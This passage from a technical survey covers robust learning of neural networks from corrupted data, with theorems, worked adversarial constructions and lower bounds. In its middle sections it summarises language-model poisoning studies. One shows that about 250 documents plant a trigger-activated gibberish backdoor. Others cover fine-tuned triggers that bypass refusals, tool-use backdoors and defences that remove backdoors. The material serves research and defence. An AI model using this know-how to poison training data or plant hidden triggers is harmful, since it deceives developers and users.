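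The lack of algorithms for clean data only partly explains why corruption has been studied less. Chen, Klivans and Meka published an algorithm for deep networks with clean labels in 2020, and six years later there was still no version for corrupted inputs and labels. Researchers also don't always have to solve the clean problem first. Zheng's October 2026 paper covers both clean and arbitrary labels.

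Theorists may also have been too pessimistic about corrupted inputs. They had known since at least 2008 that a class of binary functions can be learned from adversarial labels if low-degree polynomials approximate it. According to Klivans and colleagues, many believed that this approach could tolerate only corrupted labels. The 2025 filtering result showed that it can also tolerate corrupted inputs.

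### Inputs without a known distribution

Robust algorithms rely on assumptions about how clean inputs are distributed. Klivans and colleagues consider such assumptions unavoidable, because there is strong evidence that learning even a linear classifier from noisy labels is computationally hard when the inputs can follow any distribution. Their learner needs a clean reference sample. For photographs or web text, someone would have to collect that sample and make sure that no adversary had tampered with it.

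Real data can also contain rare but genuine inputs that look like outliers. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. The learner clips extreme values at a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the influence of poisoned examples but also loses some of the useful information.

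Theorists have developed the theory of learning ReLU networks from clean data even though it also relies on Gaussian inputs. The robust results for binary classes are more general, covering all log-concave distributions and random ±1 vectors. But a wrong assumption about the distribution is more dangerous when the data are contaminated, because the held-out examples a learner would use to check its predictions may be corrupted too. The need for a known distribution therefore explains the lack of practical robust algorithms better than it explains the lack of theorems.

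### Networks that cope with wrong labels

Large networks can fit every label in their training data, even wrong ones, and often still predict well on new inputs. Madhow and Wang proved a version of this for randomly drawn networks. If a few wrong labels do little harm in practice, researchers may see less need for a theory of corrupted data. This explanation is plausible but hard to document, because researchers rarely publish their reasons for not studying something.

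A model can predict well on ordinary inputs and still have a backdoor. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies a simple classifier trained on two Gaussian clusters, where an adversary adds a trigger to a fraction π of the examples in one class and changes their labels. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only by an amount of order π², which is 0.0001 for π = 0.01 if the hidden constant is 1. High accuracy on a clean test set is therefore not evidence that the training data were harmless.

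### When 250 documents are enough

Experiments on poisoning go back more than a decade. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) lists work on classical classifiers, deep networks, models that learn continuously from new data, and large language models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describe the largest pretraining poisoning experiments to that date in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

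Larger models normally train on more data, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The same 250 documents, with about 420,000 tokens in total, therefore made up a much smaller share of the data for the largest model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | 100 documents | 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Failed | Worked |
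| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | Failed | Worked |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Failed | Worked |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Failed | Worked |

The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and with 250 or 500 poisoned documents the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. According to Anthropic, the backdoor in the 600-million-parameter model began to work after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with all three amounts of data.

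The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller data set. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

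The study has important limits. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the language of the output. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. Anthropic also says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

*SilentCall* (2026) found a similar pattern for a backdoor in a model's use of software tools, but with a higher threshold. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. It often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. The share of clean data still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden, because the model learns from clean examples to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

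*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poisoned text that makes a model favour one answer over another without any trigger. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised a 65-million-parameter model's preference for the favoured answer from 55.3% to 73.9%, but poisoning 0.001% raised it only to 58.3%. The effect of a given share was roughly the same across model sizes. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. For a model of fixed size, a larger share also means more poisoned tokens, so these results do not separate the effect of the share from that of the number.

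### Counts and fractions

Theorists usually fix the corrupted fraction η and let the sample grow, so the number of corrupted examples grows too. At η = 0.1%, an adversary could write about 155,000 documents of average length in the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model. In the experiment, 250 were enough. If the number of corrupted documents is fixed instead, η tends to zero as the data set grows, and a guarantee such as 2η + ε suggests that the harm should disappear.

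The experiments are consistent with this guarantee, because 2η + ε bounds the average error on fresh clean inputs. Clean inputs almost never contain the trigger, so a model can satisfy the bound and still produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

A small regression example shows why more clean data may not help. Suppose every input has an extra coordinate z, which is 0 in the clean examples and 1 in m poisoned ones. The labels of the poisoned examples are too high by 5. A learner chooses the coefficient c of z to minimise the total squared error plus a penalty of 100c². With enough clean data to fix the other coefficients, the part that depends on c is m(5 − c)² + 100c², so

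c = 5m/(m + 100)

With m = 10, c is about 0.45, and with m = 250 it is about 3.6. The formula does not include the number of clean examples because they contain no information about z. But if the penalty applied to the average error instead of the total, c would depend on the fraction of examples that are poisoned. The training method can therefore affect whether the number or the fraction of poisoned examples matters.

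Seddik and Seddik propose a partial explanation for language models. In their setting, a linear classifier needs a trigger whose strength grows like π^(−1/2) as the poisoned fraction π shrinks. If the model also has a quadratic unit that can adapt to the trigger, the required strength grows only like π^(−1/4), so reducing π by a factor of 10,000 requires a trigger 10 times stronger instead of 100 times.

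They present this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned samples, but it still depends on the poisoned fraction. The share of poisoned tokens fell by a factor of about 22 from Souly and colleagues' smallest model to their largest. Under the formula for the quadratic unit, that drop would require a trigger about 2.2 times stronger, but the experiment used the same trigger for every model. The analysis also covers only one quadratic unit and assumes unlimited training data.

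The poisoned fraction is still a natural measure for general damage to a model's performance. Halder and colleagues prove that, when the training objective is smooth, the loss on clean data usually rises with the square of this fraction, so reducing the fraction by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10,000. But the damage to their language models followed a power law with a non-integer exponent that changed with model size and training time. Their regression problem with extreme examples shows how such exponents can arise. For one choice of how common these examples are, the exponent is 3/2 when data are plentiful and 2/3 when the sample size grows in proportion to the dimension. A hundredfold reduction in the poisoned fraction then reduces the damage by a factor of 1,000 in the first case and about 22 in the second.

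### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Some theorems about backdoors do not involve η. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers adversaries who use the labels of poisoned examples to teach a model a rule for recognising triggers. If the training succeeds, the model has learned the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the adversary used can recover it by running the same training. An adversary cannot install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn efficiently. In experiments on four language models, the adversary failed to install a rule based on the Learning with Rounding problem, and the defender failed to recover it. However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which may be hard to obtain in practice.

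*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove backdoors without detecting them or seeing a trigger. This is useful because earlier work showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user draws a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so the majority answer over many repetitions is almost certainly right. This works even if the program always gives a wrong answer when asked for x + y directly.

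Goldwasser and colleagues apply this idea to models whose correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. To label a suspicious input, the defender queries the model at random inputs related to it and combines the answers. Each query on its own looks like an ordinary input, so a model that is accurate on average will probably answer it correctly. Querying only nearby inputs would be unsafe, because an adversary can corrupt a whole neighbourhood. The number of poisoned examples does not matter as long as the model is accurate on average.

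Another of their methods produces an entire clean model when the labels are close to a Boolean function from a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of a few inputs. They also prove that no such defence can work for every data distribution. The linear method relies on identities such as f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b), which fail even for a single ReLU. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(0) is 0.

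## Where the proofs fail when depth and corruption are combined

The subspace search finds the directions on which a deep network depends, and polynomial filters remove harmful inputs. The known proofs fail at five points when we combine these methods to learn a deep network from corrupted data, filtering first and then searching. The lower bounds cited here are theorems. The attacks are worked examples, which show that a particular proof or algorithm fails but not that every algorithm must. The ways around these attacks are conjectures.

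### Slices that fill up with corrupted examples

For a single ReLU with a unit weight vector w, we can keep only the examples with labels above 2, as in the method of Chen and colleagues. On clean data, these are 2.3% of the examples, and their inputs have a second moment of 5.75 along w and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

Now let v be a direction perpendicular to w. An adversary takes the 1% of inputs that lie furthest along v, those with v·x above 2.33, and changes their labels to 2.1. This adds only about 0.03 to the target's squared loss. The slice grows to 3.25% of the data, and its second moments become

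along w: (0.1307 + 0.01 × 0.869)/0.0325 ≈ 4.3

along v: (0.0720 + 0.0228 × 0.928)/0.0325 ≈ 2.9

In each line, the first term comes from inputs that are extreme in that direction and the second from the rest of the slice. The second moment is still 1 in every direction perpendicular to both w and v. With 100,000 examples in 1000 dimensions, chance alone would produce values of up to about 2.4, so v looks like a real direction. The clean-label proof requires the eigenvector of every large eigenvalue to be close to the hidden subspace, which is no longer true.

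A higher threshold makes the attack stronger because it shrinks the clean part of the slice but not the corrupted part. If the learner keeps only examples with labels above 3 and the adversary raises its labels to match, the second moment is 6.5 along v and only 2.2 along w. The same problem affects any step that keeps only a small share of the data. The table shows what an adversary can do by corrupting 1% of the data.

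| Step | Share of clean examples kept | Corrupted share of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Labels above 2, single ReLU | 2.3% | 31% |
| Labels above 3, single ReLU | 0.13% | 88% |
| Slice guaranteed by the proof for K = 2, Λ = 1 | 0.008% | 99% |
| Magnifying the neighbourhood of a candidate direction by 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

The last row refers to the refinement step for positive sums of ReLUs, which keeps inputs that are nearly perpendicular to a candidate. An adversary who knows the target can relabel all of these inputs. Zheng limits this damage by stopping the refinement sooner for lighter units and for larger errors in the average labels.

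### What it costs to keep false directions

Diakonikolas and colleagues, in their 2025 work on real-valued multi-index models, allow for false directions by keeping every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds a threshold. In the example, the learner would keep both w and v. Keeping v does not harm the final prediction because, apart from sampling error, dividing the cells more finely never increases the error of a table of average labels.

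An adversary who changes only labels cannot create many strong false directions. If it splits its 1% equally among ten directions, the second moment along each is only about 1.3. More generally, the proof bounds the overall size of the influence matrix, which limits how many eigenvalues can exceed the threshold.

With adversarial labels, the proof has to allow for many more rounds. It measures progress by taking perpendicular unit vectors that span the hidden subspace and adding up the squared lengths of the parts that the search has not yet found. This total starts at K, and each new vector lowers it by nearly 1 when the labels are clean. When they are adversarial, the proof guarantees one useful vector per round, but that vector may have only a small component β in a missing direction, which lowers the total by just β². For K = 2 and β = 0.1, that allows up to 200 rounds, each of which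 can also add false directions.

Each extra vector multiplies the number of cells in the final table, so the (1/ε)^O(K) factor in the running time for clean labels becomes 2^poly(K/ε).

If the adversary can also alter inputs, it can move 1% of the examples to v·x = 5 and give them labels above 2. The second moment is then 8.4 along v and still 4.3 along w. In 1000 dimensions these inputs can have an ordinary length, but they raise the variance of the whole sample along v to 1.24. A filter applied before the learner uses the labels would detect this. To keep the variance below 1.05, the adversary would have to place its points at about v·x = 2.4, close to where they lie in the label-only attack.

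The most plausible workaround is therefore to filter the whole sample first and treat the surviving fake examples as if only their labels were wrong. However, the search also divides the data into cells by position, and a filter on the whole sample controls averages over all cells, not within each one. An adversary could concentrate its examples in the cells that contain the signal. It can spoil only a few of these cells if they are common, but for deep ReLU networks the proof guarantees only that they hold about exp(−K³Λ²/ε²) of the data, ignoring constants. For K = 2, Λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, that is about 10⁻¹⁴.

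### Hiding a network from low-degree moments

Even without altered inputs, some ReLU networks can't be learned robustly from second moments. For a single ReLU, though, an adversary can hide the direction only by adding a lot to the target's loss. If every slice had the same moments up to degree 2 as the full data, the labels would be uncorrelated with every Hermite polynomial of degree 1 or 2. The target's terms at those degrees have an average square of 1/4 + 1/(4π) ≈ 0.33, out of a total of 0.5, so the adversary would have to add at least 0.33 to the target's loss.

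Hiding the eight-ReLU function G takes much less corruption. G depends on two coordinates and has no biases, so G(x) = r·g(θ), where r is the distance from the origin in the plane and θ is the angle. The adversary can replace every label with 1.25·g(θ), where 1.25 is the average value of r, so that the labels depend only on the angle. G then has a squared loss of about 0.025, or 21% of the average of G(x)².

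In any slice of these labels, r has its usual distribution. Rotating the plane by 90° leaves g unchanged, so the angles come in sets of four, 90° apart. Each coordinate therefore has mean 0 and second moment 1 in every slice, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. All moments up to degree 3 match those of the full data, so a search based on quadratic polynomials finds nothing.

The same attack works on the larger networks with 2k weight vectors of alternating sign around a circle, where it hides all moments below degree k. The labels then meet both conditions of the statistical query (SQ) lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues, so an SQ algorithm needs complexity d^Ω(k) to achieve a loss well below 79% of the target's average square, even though OPT is at most 21% of it. Therefore, no SQ algorithm whose complexity is a fixed power of d can guarantee a loss of 3·OPT + ε for all these networks,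 although the power is 2 when the labels are clean.

An adversary who may corrupt only 1% of the examples cannot carry out this attack, because it changes nearly every label by a small amount. The attack is also limited because the Lipschitz constant of these networks, once they are scaled to an average square of 1, grows roughly in proportion to k. One way to avoid the attack is to let the power of d grow with Λ, as polynomial regression already does, but the running time is then impractical even for moderate Λ. Another is to consider only networks whose low-degree moments cannot cancel, such as positive sums of ReLUs, though this excludes most deep networks.

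### Moments that are too large to filter

Positive sums of ReLUs are protected against cancellation, but standard filtering is too slow for them. The fully polynomial algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses moments whose degree grows like log(k/ε), and it works with them in compressed form, whereas a standard filter checks all polynomials of a given degree. For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, the algorithm might need degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree in 1000 dimensions has about 2 × 10³⁸ coefficients. In general, filtering at the degree the algorithm needs takes time d^O(log(k/ε)), which grows faster than any polynomial.

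But the learner does not need all these polynomials. At each stage it estimates a compressed matrix with (kd)² entries, or 10⁸ in the example. Zheng proves that on clean data, before a final rescaling, the estimate of any linear combination of these entries with a coefficient vector of length one has variance at most order q·2^q, where q is the degree. This bound does not depend on d. The filter for means works whenever the covariance is bounded, so in principle the learner could use it on the compressed matrices. The error would be √η times a polynomial in k/ε, because q is logarithmic in k/ε.

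This seems the most promising route to a polynomial-time learner for positive sums with corrupted inputs, but it would tolerate very little corruption. At degree 18, these bounds give an error of about 160,000·√η. The error would stay below 0.0025, the smallest output weight that matters in the example, only if η were below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The filter would also need a covariance matrix with (kd)⁴ = 10¹⁶ entries, unless it could work without writing out the matrix.

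The clean algorithms draw fresh examples at every stage, so the compressed space from one stage is independent of the data used in the next. An adversary who sees the whole sample can break this independence by corrupting the first batch based on the clean examples in the second. A proof would then have to cover every compressed space the adversary could produce.

For a single halfspace with random ±1 inputs, *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* avoids computationally intensive filters. After removing outliers, the algorithm discards examples whose weighted sum over the known large weights is above order 1/√ε. It then finds the remaining weights by minimising ReLU(1 − z/ε), where z is the label times the weighted sum. This loss is convex in the weights, so the step takes time polynomial in d/ε. For several ReLUs with unknown directions, the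 loss is not convex in the weights, and the learner would still have to find the directions first.

### The inputs to the second layer

A learner could also try to recover a deep network one layer at a time. To use the filter, it must know how clean data are distributed, but the inputs to the second hidden layer are the outputs of the first, and their distribution depends on the unknown weights. For example, two ReLUs without biases are both zero on 25% of Gaussian inputs if their weight vectors are perpendicular, and on 33% if the vectors are 60° apart. Extra zeros could therefore come from corruption or from a smaller angle.

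Filtering the original inputs does not solve this. For example, a second-layer unit that computes max(0, |x₁| − 1000|x₂|) is non-zero on about one input in 1,600. An adversary can replace 1% of the examples with inputs that have x₂ = 0 and whose other coordinates are ordinary Gaussian draws. This lowers the second moment of x₂ from 1 to 0.99, which is too small a change for a filter that tolerates 1% corruption to detect. But about 94% of the examples that activate the unit are now fake. If the next layer multiplies the unit's output by 50, the scaled output has an average square of about 1 on clean inputs, so the learner cannot ignore the unit.

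Once the learner has estimated the first layer, it could generate Gaussian inputs, pass them through that layer and use the outputs as a clean reference sample. The filter of Klivans and colleagues works for any hypercontractive distribution that the learner can sample. But for the unit in the example, the average fourth power is about 5,700 times the square of the average square, compared with 3 times for a Gaussian. With a ratio that large, the condition in the 2018 regression algorithm allows a corruption rate of at most about 0.00004. The learner would also have to be able to recover the first layer, but different sets of weights can produce the same network.

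A newer method, from November 2026 work on classifiers by Diakonikolas and colleagues, requires less knowledge of the input distribution and assumes only that it is logconcave. The learner combines many weak predictors, each trained on a part of the data that earlier predictors handled badly. The selected part no longer has a logconcave distribution. The algorithm therefore looks for a low-dimensional subspace that contains any difference between the low-degree moments of the selected inputs and those of the full data. It uses this subspace to divide the inputs into convex regions, so that the two sets of moments nearly agree within most regions. Where they do, a low-degree polynomial predicts the label slightly better than chance.

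Contamination also changes a distribution, so a similar division might isolate fake inputs. The algorithm can run on statistical queries with a tolerance of 1/poly(d/ε) when K is fixed, so it already withstands an equally small fraction of corrupted inputs and labels. But the theorem cannot be applied directly to the second layer, because each ReLU without a bias outputs exactly zero on half the inputs, and a distribution with such a spike at zero is not logconcave. The theorem also covers only functions with finitely many output values.

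### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Suppose the learner makes an error of 0.01 in the first layer, and each of the next five layers can double it. The final error can then be 0.01 × 2⁵ = 0.32. With clean data, the learner can bring the final error back down to about 0.01 by reducing the first-layer error to 0.0003. This takes about 1,000 times as many examples if the error falls like one over the square root of the number of examples.

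With corrupted data, the robust estimate of a single ReLU's weight vector has an error of order √η, however large the sample. If every layer started from an error of this kind, keeping the final error below 0.1 would require √η to be at most 0.1/32, so η could be at most about 0.00001. This is a worst case, since a layer that doubles some errors may shrink most others. But an adversary can choose the direction of the error, so the learner cannot assume that the error will shrink.

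In the subspace search, errors pass from round to round, though not from layer to layer. In the proof of Chen and colleagues, the first direction must be accurate to about exp(−K³Λ²/ε²), up to a constant in the exponent, for a final squared error of ε². With K = 2, Λ = 1 and a squared error of 0.25, that is about 10⁻¹⁴. The clean-label version by Diakonikolas and colleagues is also sensitive to these errors, because a slightly tilted direction moves the boundaries of the cells, which are exponentially small in the proof. Even with cells 0.01 wide, a tilt of 0.001 can make the labels appear to depend on a false direction with a slope of about 0.1.

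Their algorithm for adversarial labels avoids this growth because it needs only a small component of a missing direction in each round, and later rounds can supply what earlier ones missed. However, it keeps a large number of vectors. Zheng controls errors more efficiently for positive sums. Each stage of the compression adds a bounded amount to the total loss and does not multiply the loss from earlier stages, so ten stages that each lose 0.001 lose at most 0.01 in total. This works because every tensor is a power of a single weight vector, and each power is the previous one combined with one more copy of the vector. Successive layers of a general network are not related in this way.

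Kernel methods and polynomial regression also avoid error growth, because they fit the whole network at once. Both take far longer as the required accuracy increases, and their guarantees for Gaussian inputs do not cover corrupted inputs.

### Which lower bounds limit a robust learner

Some known lower bounds apply to every robust learner, while others apply only to learners that must match OPT exactly or nearly.

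| Lower bound | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Some networks with two hidden layers and biases are hard to learn from clean labels | Every efficient robust learner for those networks |
| Under bounded contamination, no learner can in general guarantee an error below 2η with a deterministic classifier, or below η with a randomized one | Every robust learner, even with unlimited time |
| Reaching OPT + ε for a single ReLU takes time d^poly(1/ε) | Only learners that must match OPT |
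| Alternating networks with labels that depend only on the angle need complexity d^Ω(k) | SQ learners that must come within a factor of about 3.7 of OPT |

The first bound still applies when an error of C·OPT is allowed, because OPT is zero when the labels are clean. The known hard networks have biases and grow with d, so the bound does not settle the case of bias-free networks with fixed K and Λ.

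The third bound does not rule out errors of C·OPT + ε, which polynomial-time algorithms achieve for a single ReLU. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a constant factor is also the best that fully polynomial algorithms can achieve for halfspaces with adversarial labels, even when the inputs are Gaussian.

Many lower bounds for adversarial labels don't carry over directly to bounded contamination, as Klivans and colleagues point out, even though contamination is the stronger form of corruption at the same rate. The hardness proof for a single ReLU based on noisy parity is one example. Its labels are 0 or 1 and look like coin tosses. A non-zero ReLU without a bias is exactly zero on half the inputs, and about half of those have the label 0, so it agrees with only about a quarter of the labels. An adversary would have to change about three quarters of the ReLU's clean labels to produce these,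 so the proof doesn't limit what a learner can achieve when only 1% of the examples are corrupted.

For corrupted labels, the main obstacle is computation rather than a lack of information. Madhow and Wang's result for random networks also covers an adversary who shifts only the labels of a randomly chosen constant fraction of the examples, but their learner can't be run in practice.
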